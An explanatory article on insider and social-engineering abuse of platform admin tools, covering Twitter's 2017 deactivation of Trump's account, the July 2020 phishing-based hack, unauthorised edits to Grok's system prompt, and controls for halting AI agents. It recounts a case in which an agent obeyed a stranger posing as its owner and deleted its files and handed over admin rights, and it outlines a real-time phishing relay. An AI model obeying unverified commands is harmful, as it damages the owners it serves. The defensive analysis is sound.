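# Insider and Social-Engineering Abuse of Platform Administrative Tools, and Who Should Be Able to Halt AI Agents

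## What administrative tools can do, and how they come to be abused

An administrative tool is internal software that lets a platform's staff view, change, suspend or delete user accounts. Social networks, email providers, marketplaces and banks all have such tools. A tool's holders are the employees and contractors who can log in to it. The tool is designed to let holders act on an account without the user's password or consent, which also makes it dangerous.

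The best-known abuses happened at Twitter (now X). A departing contractor deactivated President Trump's account in 2017, and in July 2020 outsiders tricked employees into giving up their logins and posted from other people's accounts. Similar powers now exist over AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools and accounts with limited human involvement. Somebody has to be able to halt an agent, temporarily or permanently, when it does damage, but anyone with that power can also halt an agent that is working properly.

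### Why platforms keep tools that override their users

Most of the need for administrative tools is routine. People forget passwords or lose the phone that received their login codes. Sometimes a thief has broken into the account and changed the recovery address, so the automatic reset page sends the reset link to the thief. Only someone who can override the account's settings can then return it to its owner. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) lists account support, the review of posts against the site's rules and the handling of user reports as uses of its internal tools. In a follow-up post, Twitter gave helping a locked-out account holder as its example of a valid reason for access. Meta had a dedicated system for such cases, "Oops" (short for Online Operations). Staff typically used it to reset the hijacked accounts of friends, family and VIPs, according to Fox Business'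 *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user accounts'*, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The employees and guards were fired for alleged abuse of the same system.

Platforms also need this access to respond to courts and emergencies. A judge may order a platform to produce a suspect's messages, or to preserve them before the suspect deletes them. A stolen account may be sending out fraudulent links every few seconds while its owner is asleep. During the July 2020 attack, Twitter stopped many accounts from posting or changing passwords to keep the attackers from seizing more accounts. It also cut its staff's access to the tools, and warned that it would respond more slowly to support requests and reports of abusive posts as a result. A platform can limit this access, but doing so makes ordinary service worse, and it can hardly eliminate the access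 altogether.

### Five powers, and what anyone can repair afterwards

"Admin access" covers five powers that a platform could grant separately. They differ most in how much of the damage staff can reverse when someone abuses them.

| Power | Over a user's account | Over an AI agent | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private data | See messages, contact details, payment records | Read its logs, its stored memory and the files it has handled | No |
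| Change login details | Replace the password, recovery address or second login factor | Rewrite its standing instructions, or assign it to another owner | Yes, if the old settings survive; whatever happened in the meantime stays |
| Act as the account | Post, send messages or buy things as the user | Issue commands as the owner | Mostly not |
| Suspend | Lock the user out for a time | Pause the agent, or revoke its credentials | Yes, apart from lost time and work left half done |
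| Delete | Erase the account and its contents | Erase the agent, or the identity by which other services recognise it | Only from a backup |

Reading can't be reversed even in part, because there is no way to take back a message that a stranger has copied. It looks like the mildest of these because it changes nothing on the account and the user may never notice.

The table lists changing an account's login details and acting as the account separately, but in practice they are nearly the same power. Twitter found that the 2020 attackers reset the password, logged in and posted, so they did not need a tool for posting as someone else. Forbidding support staff to act as a user therefore provides little protection if they can still change the user's login details unsupervised.

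Deleted data can be restored as long as a backup exists, so the backup should have at least as much protection as the delete button. Many organisations use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a checklist. It has a separate entry for having two people approve the deletion or destruction of a backup.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law governs the stopping of machines, separates two parts of an AI agent. The language model only produces output, such as a request to send an email. A surrounding program carries out the request and holds the credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open other services. Staff can therefore halt an agent without relying on the model to stop. If they revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection, the model's further requests have no effect. The study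 distinguishes a hard stop, which revokes the system's identity and authorisations, from a soft stop, which removes its permissions or its access to tools.

Neither kind of stop reverses what the agent has already done, and either can cause further problems. Tasks the agent scheduled may still run, and instructions it sent to other systems are not withdrawn. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can release heat and pressure that the running process kept under control, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. How well the comparison fits depends on the agent's job. An agent that sorts a mailbox can stop at any moment, but one that is halfway through moving a payroll from one bank to another probably can't, unless someone finishes the work by hand. An abuser also benefits because a halted agent, unlike a suspended user, may not notice or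 complain, so its owner may learn of the halt only when the work fails to arrive.

Commands given in the owner's name can do more harm than a halt, because a single command may trigger several of the other powers. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and then gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. The stranger had no administrative tool, but he gained much of what one would have given him because the agent failed to check who was speaking.

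### Three routes to abuse

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), broadly defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. For administrative tools, a narrower definition is more useful, in which an insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it or through whom someone else misuses it.

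The holder may choose the abuse, for money, out of spite or from plain curiosity about a celebrity's messages.

An outsider may use social engineering, which means deceiving a person, instead of breaking software, to gain access or get something done. Sometimes the outsider obtains the login of someone who holds the tool and uses it himself, and sometimes he talks the holder into using the tool for him. CISA revised its insider threat guide on 9 September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new edition covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people.

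Or the holder may be careless and reuse a password that thieves already have, leave a session open on a shared computer, or act on the wrong account.

Published schemes classify insider threats slightly differently. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* divides them into intentional and unintentional, and splits the unintentional ones into negligence, where people know the policy and ignore it, and accident. The scheme closest to the three routes comes from Intel 471, a security company, which sorts insiders into malicious, manipulated and negligent. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins* reports the company's view that negligent insiders probably create the most risk to cloud services, followed by manipulated ones. That ranking covers cloud logins in general and may not hold for administrative tools, where a single login can open any account on the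 platform and is worth a good deal of an attacker's time and money.

"Careless" is a harsh word for some of the people on the third route, and it can lead employers to choose the wrong remedy. *Our Approach*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, separates negligent insiders, who know the risk and don't care, from mistaken ones, who slip while juggling security with other demands, and "outsmarted" ones, whom an adversary has fooled with a trick not yet covered in training. MITRE warns that sending the mistaken and the outsmarted to remedial training, as if they had been negligent, may teach them that vigilance is hopeless. It gives no figures for this, but it is right that different problems need different remedies, since a clearer screen might prevent a slip but won't stop someone from taking a bribe.

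The platform has to choose a remedy from records that may not show whether an employee was bribed, deceived or mistaken. In an invented example, Maria works in support at a company that hosts agents for other businesses. One afternoon the tool records that Maria's login paused agent 4471 at 14:02, with the reason "owner reports fraud". Agent 4471 books lorries for a supermarket chain, and the deliveries stop. Maria may have taken money from a rival chain. She may have believed a caller who posed as the supermarket's head of security and told her that thieves had hijacked the agent. Or she may have had a genuine report of fraud about agent 4417 and swapped two digits. The record is identical in all three cases, although the stated reason is a lie in the first, sincere but false in the second, and true of a different agent in the third.

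It would also be the same if thieves really had hijacked agent 4471 and Maria had done her job well.

More detailed records help somewhat. If the caller had talked Maria out of her password and logged in himself, the record might show an unfamiliar device or location. It shows no such sign when the account holder takes the action herself. Rex Booth, head of security at the identity-software firm SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when credentials are legitimate, malice, honest error and a compromised account are very hard to tell apart. His firm sells products for this problem, so he has an interest in its difficulty, but the records support his point. An entry of this sort contains only a login, an action, a time and any reason the holder typed, so it doesn't show the actual motive.

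### Wrongful halts and failed halts

Maria could also have erred by doing nothing. Suppose she distrusts the caller, rings the supermarket's published number and gets no answer until evening, and thieves have controlled the agent all along.

A wrongful halt is one that nobody should have ordered, whether the cause was malice, deception or mistake. A failed halt is one that was needed but did not happen, came too late or did not take effect. Even a delay of seconds can be too long. In one scenario in Perez, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. A halt can also succeed at one company but fail overall, since an agent may be working through several companies' services at once and may keep running on the others.

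A rule that makes one of these errors rarer tends to make the other more common. Perez finds this tradeoff even in the red stop button beside an escalator. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing tightened round his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The Boston authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is consistent with the campaign having worked, but one incident is weak evidence,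 and nobody has reported how the campaign affected the number of pranks.

NIST's rule on emergency power switches for computer rooms, as reprinted by Open Security Architecture, requires an organisation to place the switches where authorised staff can easily reach them and to protect them from unauthorised activation. The organisation must decide how to reconcile the two requirements.

The standard measures against insider abuse all affect this balance. Least privilege means giving each person only the access that the present task needs. NIST's wording, in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, extends the principle to programs that act on a user's behalf, which would include agents. Standing access, which a person holds whether or not a task calls for it, tends to grow. Help Net Security describes permissions accumulating over an employee's years in a company, with hardly anyone reviewing them.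 With just-in-time access, the system grants access for one task and withdraws it automatically after a set time. Measures like these reduce the number of people who could order a wrongful halt at any given time, but they reduce the number who could order a necessary halt by just as much.

Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person controls all its steps. For example, under the NIST text at STIG Viewer, staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. An audit log records who did what and when, and the people it covers cannot alter it. It doesn't slow down anyone's work, though it can't prevent abuse by itself.

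A two-person rule goes further. An action takes effect only when two authorised people have both approved it, and the second of them is the approver. NIST calls this dual authorization, and the version in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* tells organisations to consider the risk it brings when a situation calls for an immediate response. NIST's glossary entry for *two-person control* requires more than approval, because each person must be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. An approver who saw only Maria's line, with its plausible reason, could not have met that requirement. When no approver answers, organisations provide break-glass access, which is emergency access that skips normal approval, raises an alarm and always leads to a later review.

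## A holder acting alone: the 2017 deactivation of President Trump's account

On 2 November 2017, a support contractor used an administrative tool he had been given for his job to take President Trump's personal Twitter account offline for 11 minutes. He had no accomplice and had not stolen anyone's login. He later described what he had done in two interviews, but the descriptions conflict, so his motive is still in doubt.

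### The afternoon of 2 November

Bahtiyar Duysak joined Twitter on 24 July 2017, according to *Ex-contractor says he shut Trump's Twitter account by accident* (Busvine, 2017), a Reuters report based on an interview. He checked possible rule violations that Twitter's automatic systems could not settle. A staffing firm, Pro Unlimited, had supplied him, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is The Man Who Deactivated The President's Twitter Account*. The assignment was meant to last six months, but he ended it early, on 2 November.

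About an hour before he was to leave the San Francisco office, the Twitter worker received a user's complaint about @realDonaldTrump, which then had nearly 42 million followers. He started the deactivation, closed his computer and left the building. At about 6:45 p.m. Eastern Time, visitors to the page began to see a message that it did not exist. The timeline in the Benton Institute's *Rogue Twitter employee deactivated President Trump's personal account on last day* has the account back by 7 p.m. Newton's (2017) article for the technology site The Verge, *Trump's account was deactivated after years of employees warning Twitter*, puts the outage shortly before 10 p.m., but that seems wrong because Twitter had published its first explanation at 8:05.

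Duysak first told his story to the news site TechCrunch. Reuters' *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump's Account* noted that, according to TechCrunch, the page did not go offline until hours after he acted. Neither Duysak nor TechCrunch explained the delay. The outage began at about 3:45 p.m. in San Francisco, so he would have had to act by early afternoon. That is plausible if he left early on his last day, but it remains unclear whether his click took the account down by itself or started a process that finished later.

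Twitter's explanation changed during the evening. At 8:05 p.m. it said that an employee had inadvertently deactivated the account through human error. About two hours later it said that a customer support employee had done it on their last day, and that it was conducting a full internal review. The second statement, as quoted in Reuters' *A Twitter Employee 'Inadvertently Deactivated' Trump's Account on Last Day at Work* (2017), dropped the word "inadvertently" but gave no motive. Quartz and the Benton Institute both took it to mean that the outage was not a mistake, which goes further than Twitter's wording.

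On Friday Twitter said it had "implemented safeguards to prevent this from happening again" and that it could not share all the details. Reuters' *Twitter employee briefly shuts Trump account, putting controls in question* reported that a representative declined to say how many employees could suspend an account, or what special protection prominent users had. Even after Duysak came forward at the end of November, Twitter would not confirm that he was responsible. BuzzFeed News had identified him through two anonymous sources.

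### What Twitter already knew about the tool

A former senior employee described the tool to BuzzFeed News as a dashboard that needed no engineering skill. "A lot" of employees could suspend an account, and a smaller group, in the hundreds, could deactivate one with a single click. Koerner and Warzel pointed out in *A Twitter Employee Shut Down Trump's Account On Their Last Day* that a suspension would have produced a different error page, so Duysak had used the power that fewer employees held. Newton's sources also said that as many as hundreds of people had access. These figures come from anonymous former employees, but two newsrooms obtained them and Twitter gave no figures of its own.

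Several of Newton's sources said that Twitter had known about the danger for years. One told him that employees had previously abused the tools on their last day by deleting accounts or handing out the badge that marks a user as verified. Twitter had caught each case quickly, and none had become public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) wrote that no employee had previously acted alone to take down a well-known person's account. Both reports may be true, since Newton's source did not say whose accounts those employees had deleted.

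Employees had asked for a procedure for escalating difficult cases to more senior staff. Many support staff with high-level access were contractors in the Philippines and Singapore, and one former employee told Newton that someone in Singapore should not be making a three-second decision about a verified account. Twitter had also discussed special protection for verified or prominent accounts, which BuzzFeed News' source called "two keys", but had never built it. In November 2016, Twitter had briefly suspended the account of its own chief executive, Jack Dorsey, who blamed an internal mistake.

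### Was he authorised?

Duysak told TechCrunch that he had not hacked anyone and had done nothing that he "wasn't authorized to do". NPR's *Man who deactivated Trump's Twitter account* (2017) reports his defence that he broke no rules. Whether he was right depends on which of two meanings "authorised" has here.

One kind of permission is technical, meaning that the software carries out the holder's command. The tool deactivated the account when the holder gave the command, so he had technical permission.

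Policy is the employer's rules for when a holder may use that permission. WSVN (2017) reported that customer service staff could suspend or remove accounts for violating the terms of service. Handling the complaint was therefore Duysak's job, and removing an account could be a proper result. But Twitter treated Trump's account as newsworthy and protected it from removal, even for posts that would normally get a user removed, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Twitter employee explains how he deactivated Trump's account* (2017). A week after the outage, Shen's *Here's Why Twitter Won't Suspend Donald Trump's Account* (2017) reported that Twitter still refused to suspend Trump, though his threats against North Korea might have seemed to break its terms. A contractor on his last afternoon almost certainly had no authority to overrule that decision, so Duysak's defence is probably wrong about policy,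 though it is sound about technical permission.

His two interviews conflict on intent. At the end of November, he told TechCrunch that he knew whose account it was and had taken an opportunity that came up by chance. He said he never thought the account would be deactivated because he believed its newsworthy status protected it. TechCrunch called his act a "throwaway gesture". In December, he told Busvine that he had not been paying attention and had mistaken the account for one of the many fake Trump accounts.

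The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If he thought the account was fake, Twitter's protection of the real one gave him no reason to expect his click to fail. He had also told TechCrunch that millions of people would act against Trump if they could, which is an odd remark if he had mistaken the account for a fake. In his favour, "throwaway gesture" is the journalist's phrase, and in both versions he acted without a plan and did not expect to silence the president. He told Busvine that some of Trump's posts broke the rule against hate speech, but he meant posts made after the outage, so the remark is weak evidence of what he wanted on 2 November.

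The versions have different consequences for policy. If the man believed the account was fake, he applied the rules to the wrong account, as Maria would have done by swapping two digits. If he was making a gesture against the real account, he knew the rules forbade it and counted on the software to refuse. If he meant to silence the president, he committed a deliberate abuse.

If the gesture version is true, Duysak knew of a policy and assumed that engineers had built it into the software, but nothing in the tool stopped him. This matters to designers of such tools because a holder who expects the system to block forbidden actions has less reason to be careful with the button.

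It was also unclear whether Duysak had broken the law. BuzzFeed News noted that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal law against hacking, might apply if he had gone well beyond his authorised access, but whether he had done so was itself unclear. The Secret Service said it was not investigating. Duysak told Busvine that his lawyer had been in contact with the FBI and had assured him that he had no case to answer. He also said he had apologised to Twitter and made peace with the company.

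### Where a control could have acted

Twitter could have intervened before the complaint arrived. It presumably knew that 2 November was Duysak's last day, and staff had abused the tools on their last days before. If Twitter had withdrawn his power to deactivate accounts that morning, it would have lost a few hours of one contractor's work. This measure mostly guards against impulsive acts, because a departing worker who plans ahead can act a day earlier, but both of Duysak's versions of events describe something unplanned.

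Twitter could also have given him narrower access from the start. He had been in the job for about four months and could remove the account of a head of state. Twitter could have limited new contractors to ordinary accounts and sent complaints about prominent ones to a small senior team, which is roughly what employees had requested. That would have helped whether he acted from spite or confusion, since a complaint about the president would never have reached his queue.

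The software could have recognised a protected account and refused to deactivate it on one person's command. The day after the deactivation, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit group, called for two-person controls on certain high-profile accounts. A second approver might have stopped the deactivation. A prominent warning showing the number of followers would have been simpler. It could have corrected someone who thought the account was fake, but it would not have stopped anyone who knew it was real.

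A delay before a command takes effect helps only if the system also alerts somebody who can cancel the command in time. If TechCrunch was right that hours passed between the click and the deactivation, there was already a delay of some kind, and the account was deactivated anyway.

Delays also carry risks. Several former employees told Newton that fast action was justified because support staff would need to disable the president's account at once if a hacker seized it. A platform could partly address this concern by letting suspensions take effect immediately and delaying only deactivations. But a contractor who wanted to silence the president could still have suspended him. Delaying deactivation would better protect the account's contents but do little to keep the account online.

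### Why so little harm followed

Twitter restored the account with all its followers and earlier tweets, as Quartz reported. The tool's limits also limited the damage. Newton wrote that support access did not let staff post from a user's account or read private messages, and a person familiar with Twitter's operations told Reuters that employees could not change or view a password. The password resets of July 2020 suggest either that the claim about passwords was too strong or that the tools had changed by then.

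The account's fame gave it some protection. Millions of people could notice that it was gone, and the White House was in touch with Twitter that night. The owner of a small shop might have spent days writing to a support address. Trump also had another channel, since TechCentral reported that the official presidential account, @POTUS, was unaffected. The timing may also have limited the harm, as his next post was about tax cuts. One former employee asked Newton to imagine a state that recruits an insider to shut down accounts at a critical moment. Eleven minutes could matter a great deal then, and the insider would need no more access than Duysak had.

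Some evidence suggests that Twitter kept its promise of new safeguards, at least for Trump. The attackers of July 2020 did not take over his account. Trusted Reviews quoted a New York Times report in which a senior administration official and a Twitter employee said that the account had received extra protection after past incidents. MyJoyOnline guessed that the 2017 deactivation was one of them. According to Fortune (2020), Twitter said that certain VIP accounts had additional protection. The attackers did take over the account of Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, so the extra protection either did not cover everyone of comparable importance or did not work for all of them.

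### The changes to Grok's instructions

A closer parallel to AI agents comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on X. Such a chatbot receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, along with each user's message. Anyone who edits the system prompt changes the answers in all later conversations without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk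 was not involved. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt. Publishing the prompt did help users detect the change, but this is a weak defence of the company's controls, since one employee had changed the answers for everybody and users had to discover it.

The next case followed within three months. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI called the change unauthorised and a violation of internal policies, and said that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". The company did not name the person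 or explain how the change got past review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had investigated the change and reversed it.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It also promised extra checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Newsday quoted instructions that were visible on GitHub on the very day of the statement, so xAI began to publish at once. That is no evidence about the other promises, which concern the company's internal workings. Publication has a limit of its own, too, because it helps only while the public copy matches the text that Grok is running on. An employee who can get round review could presumably alter the running text and leave the copy alone.

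The company that decides what is authorised is also the only source for the claim that the changes to Grok's prompt were unauthorised. This leaves a doubt that did not arise at Twitter. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted long-standing questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons. If a superior had asked for either change, the employee would have been following instructions, and outsiders would have seen the same output. This is a suspicion, and Babuschkin denied it for the February change. VentureBeat also quoted Grok's replies blaming a rogue employee, but a chatbot's replies are not independent evidence of who edited its prompt.

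### One account silenced, one system changed for everyone

| | Trump's account, 2017 | Grok, February 2025 | Grok, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical permission | One click by one holder | One employee could make the change alone | Someone found a way past review |
| Policy | Removal for rule violations, but almost certainly not of this account | Unclear; xAI appealed to its culture and values | Against internal policies, according to xAI |
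| Intent | Disputed; his own versions conflict | To help, according to xAI | Unknown |
| How people noticed | The page was missing | Users read the instructions | Grok gave off-topic answers |
| What repair could not undo | 11 minutes of silence | Answers already given | Answers already given |

Duysak deactivated one account, and anyone who looked for the page could see that something was wrong. An edit to a system prompt reaches every user, but users see only an answer, which may look normal. People noticed the May change because it made Grok change the subject to South Africa. The February change was subtler, since a user who asked about misinformation would have had little reason to suspect that some sources had been left out of the answer. People discovered that change by reading the prompt.

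Twitter could also repair the damage more fully, by putting the account back as it had been. xAI could restore the old instructions, but it could not retract what people had already read and perhaps repeated.

Halting an AI agent resembles the 2017 deactivation, and rewriting its instructions resembles the changes to Grok, but rewriting can also stop an agent from working. Someone who cannot use the stop button but can edit the instructions might tell the agent to decline every task or to wait for an approval that never comes. The agent would still appear to be running, so its owner might take longer to notice than if it had disappeared. Strict rules for the stop button are therefore not enough if a single employee can edit the instructions without review.

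## An outsider using employees' access: the Twitter compromise of July 2020

On 15 July 2020, attackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and several cryptocurrency companies, and used them to promise to double any bitcoin that readers sent. The attackers had no login at Twitter when they started. They telephoned employees, posed as the company's IT department and obtained four employees' credentials, according to a law firm's summary of the official investigation (Orrick, 2020). Unlike Duysak, who misused access that Twitter had given him, they used other people's access, and within about a day they could take over almost any account on the service.

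The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms in the state, carried out that investigation and published its report on 14 October 2020. Twitter had already given a shorter account, which matches the report on the main steps.

### A call about the VPN

The first calls came on the afternoon of 14 July, according to the regulator's report, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*. The caller said he was from the help desk and was following up on a problem the employee had reported with the virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that lets staff at home reach the company's internal systems.

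The callers' story of a VPN fault was believable because such faults had been common since March, when Twitter moved its staff to remote work because of the pandemic. Someone who called a dozen employees would probably reach one who was hoping to hear from IT. The callers also seem to have looked up employees' job titles and basic duties beforehand, according to SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials*, and the conversations may have taught them more about how Twitter worked. Employees at home had to decide alone whether to trust the caller, who was waiting on the line, whereas in an office they could have walked down the hall to check.

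Some employees did not believe the caller and reported the calls to Twitter's internal fraud monitoring team. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* notes that the regulator did not specify what the team did next. That is a serious gap, because a prompt warning to everyone with access to the account tools might have stopped the attack. CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* dates Twitter's first alert from these employees to 15 July, so the team may have had only hours to act.

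### Why the second login step did not help

Twitter asked for a second proof of identity besides the password, which employees gave with their phones. The attackers got round it with a false website. It looked identical to Twitter's VPN login page and had a similar address, and the caller steered the employee to it. The regulator's description, as TechTarget quotes it, comes down to five steps:

1. The employee typed a username and password into the false page.
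2. The attackers entered the same details into the real page as he typed.
3. The real page accepted the password and asked the employee to confirm the login.
4. The employee, who was expecting such a request, confirmed it.
5. Twitter's network let the attackers in.

The login system did not malfunction. The request confirmed that the employee was taking part in a login at that moment, but it could not show which website he was looking at.

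Published accounts differ on the form of this second step. Epstein Becker Green's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack* describes a notification on the employee's phone, while CPO Magazine describes verification by text message. The difference matters little here. A one-time code expires too soon to help a thief who finds it an hour later, but an attacker already at the real login page needs only a few seconds to enter it. A physical security key that checks the site's address would have sent the false page nothing the attacker could use.

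### From an ordinary login to the account tools

The attackers first obtained the login of an employee who had no access to the administrative tools. They used it to read Twitter's internal websites, which explained how to reach other applications, and they learned which colleagues did have access to the tools. Then they called those colleagues with the same story about the VPN. Twitter also described this progression.

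The first login was therefore useful mainly for finding out whom to call next. A company that trained and protected only the employees with access to its administrative tools would have left this route open, since any ordinary employee's account was enough to identify them. The login also made the second round of calls more dangerous than the first, because the caller could now use Twitter's own documentation to talk about its systems.

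An early competing explanation was that an insider had helped. Menn, Paul and Satter (2020) report in *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to* that people on the forums these attackers used had boasted since at least 2017 of having "Twitter plugs" or "Twitter reps", meaning cooperative employees. The regulator found no evidence that any employee had knowingly helped. If the regulator is right, four employees were tricked into giving away their logins within about a day. That is a bad sign for any safeguard that relies on a second employee's approval, because the same caller could trick the approver too.

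### Usernames first, bitcoin second

Before taking over Obama's account, the attackers targeted very short usernames, such as a single word, letter or number. Twitter's earliest users had claimed these names, and collectors trade them as status symbols. The Record's *Teenage Twitter hacker pleads guilty, will serve 3 years in prison* (2021) describes how Graham Ivan Clark, the Florida teenager who led the attack, found partners for this trade. He told two other young men that he worked at Twitter and supported the claim by changing the settings on an account that belonged to one of them. The three then advertised on OGUsers, a forum for buying and selling usernames. One buyer agreed to pay $10,000 for a single account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*.

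On 15 July the attackers used some of the stolen accounts to post screenshots of Twitter's internal tool, according to National Law Review's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Report on Recent Twitter Hack*. This suggests they weren't trying to keep their access for long. At about 2 p.m. they turned to accounts with large followings and began posting the bitcoin messages.

| What happened | Number | Source |
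|---|---|---|
| Employees who gave up their logins | 4 | Orrick |
| Accounts targeted | 130 | Twitter |
| Accounts the attackers posted from | 45 | Twitter |
| Accounts whose private messages they opened | 36 | Twitter |
| Accounts whose full data they downloaded | 7 (at first "up to eight") | Twitter |
| Further download requests that failed | 52 | CPO Magazine |
| Bitcoin taken | Just over $118,000 | Orrick |

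Several press and legal sources conflate the first two account figures and report that more than 100 accounts advertised the scam. Twitter's figure of 45 is better, though it may slightly overstate how many advertised the scam, since some of those accounts may have posted only screenshots.

The attackers also tried to download account histories, each in a single file. Twitter followed up such requests by hand, and this slow check stopped most of them. Fifty-two downloads failed, and the seven that succeeded were all for accounts without the verification badge. No comparable check protected private messages, so the attackers could open the inboxes of 36 accounts, including that of an elected official in the Netherlands.

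Most of the money that victims tried to send never reached the attackers. Lincoln Daily News' *Twitter hacking spree alarms experts concerned about the platform's security* reports that about 400 transfers had gone through by the evening, worth a combined $120,000, or roughly $300 each. National Law Review reports that cryptocurrency exchanges blocked more than $1 million in further transfers. If none of those were repeat attempts by the same people, the exchanges stopped about 90% of the money.

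The sum was small given the access the attackers had. In 2013 someone hijacked the Associated Press's account and posted a false report of an attack on the White House, and the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. The New York regulator cited that case because the 2020 attackers could have tried the same thing from dozens of accounts at once.

### More than a thousand people to call

According to two former employees cited by Menn and colleagues, more than 1,000 people, including staff at outside contractors, could change account settings and hand control to others in early 2020. Twitter would not comment on that figure. A few days later, *Twitter's Security Woes Included Broad Access to User Accounts* (Robertson, Mehrotra and Wagner, 2020) reported that 1,500 people reset accounts, looked into breaches and reviewed posts, and a Twitter spokeswoman confirmed the number. Given those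 duties, some of the 1,500 may not have had the power to hand over an account.

The more employees have access, the better a caller's chances, because he needs to fool only one of them. If each call has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* calls succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one call in twenty works, a caller has a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five calls and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. He would soon run out of people to try if only five employees had access, but with a thousand he can keep calling until somebody believes him. The formula assumes that the calls don't affect one another, which is true only if nobody passes on a warning. Each failed call ought to make the next one harder, and some Twitter employees did raise the alarm, but too late or to too little effect.

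Former employees also told Robertson and colleagues that Twitter's records of tool use were easy to falsify. In 2017 and 2018, some contractors wrote bogus requests for help with the accounts of celebrities such as Beyoncé and assigned the requests to themselves, so that the records showed a proper reason for looking at the celebrities' data, including their approximate locations. This happened so often that the security team struggled to keep track. Twitter's spokeswoman disputed that oversight was lax. She said that staff had access only to the tools they needed and that nothing suggested Twitter's support contractors had played a part in the July attack.

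Two former security officials said that the board heard about the danger of insider access almost every year from 2015 to 2019 but put other things first. Four people familiar with the presentations said that the presentations did not always make the problem sound urgent. A week after the attack, Dorsey, the chief executive, acknowledged to investors that the company "fell behind" both in protecting employees against deception and in restricting its internal tools.

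The extra protection that Trump's account received after 2017 seems to have been a limit on how many people could access it. Menn and colleagues report that Twitter allowed far fewer people to access the accounts of national leaders. If this rule covered only leaders in office, it would have left Biden and Obama exposed. John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, wanted the company to go much further and require two people for key changes to any account with more than 10,000 followers.

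### Silencing everyone to stop a few

Once the bitcoin messages appeared, Twitter had to stop the attackers from posting, but it did not know which accounts they controlled. It took down the false posts and locked the accounts it knew about, but the attackers kept taking over others. Blocking password changes prevented further takeovers but did not stop posts from accounts the attackers already held, so Twitter also stopped verified accounts in general from posting. In the following days, it also kept accounts locked if their passwords had changed in the past month, although it believed that the attackers had compromised only a small subset of them, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Twitter stepped up search to fill top security job ahead of hack* (2020).

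Mediaite's *Twitter Locks Verified Accounts After Hackers Target Prominent Users* (2020) reported that verified users could still retweet but could not write their own posts. Journalists such as Ben Collins of NBC News switched to spare accounts without the badge. This let them keep reporting, but readers could not use the badge to check that these accounts were genuine, on an evening when they had unusual reason to doubt it.

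The block silenced several National Weather Service accounts while tornadoes were crossing the Midwest, according to Fox News. The service's office in Lincoln, Illinois, had more than 17,000 followers on Twitter. WGLT, a local public radio station, found that the office posted no original tweets between 4:49 and 7:38 p.m., while tornado watches and warnings were in effect for McLean County and people were reporting tornadoes between the towns of Gridley and Chenoa. Nobody had hacked the office's account. During that time, people who relied on Twitter got no new warnings from the local forecasters, though the Weather Service also sends warnings by radio and to mobile phones.

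The block may have lasted for as long as the attackers had access. CPO Magazine says that Twitter had removed their access by 8:41 p.m. If that is New York time, the Lincoln office, which is an hour behind, began posting again three minutes earlier. The timing could be a coincidence, but lifting the block before shutting the attackers out would have let them start again. On the same assumption about the time zone, they kept their access for more than six hours after the first bitcoin messages. If Twitter kept the block in place until it could shut them out, the time it took to find the stolen logins also kept users who had done nothing wrong from posting.

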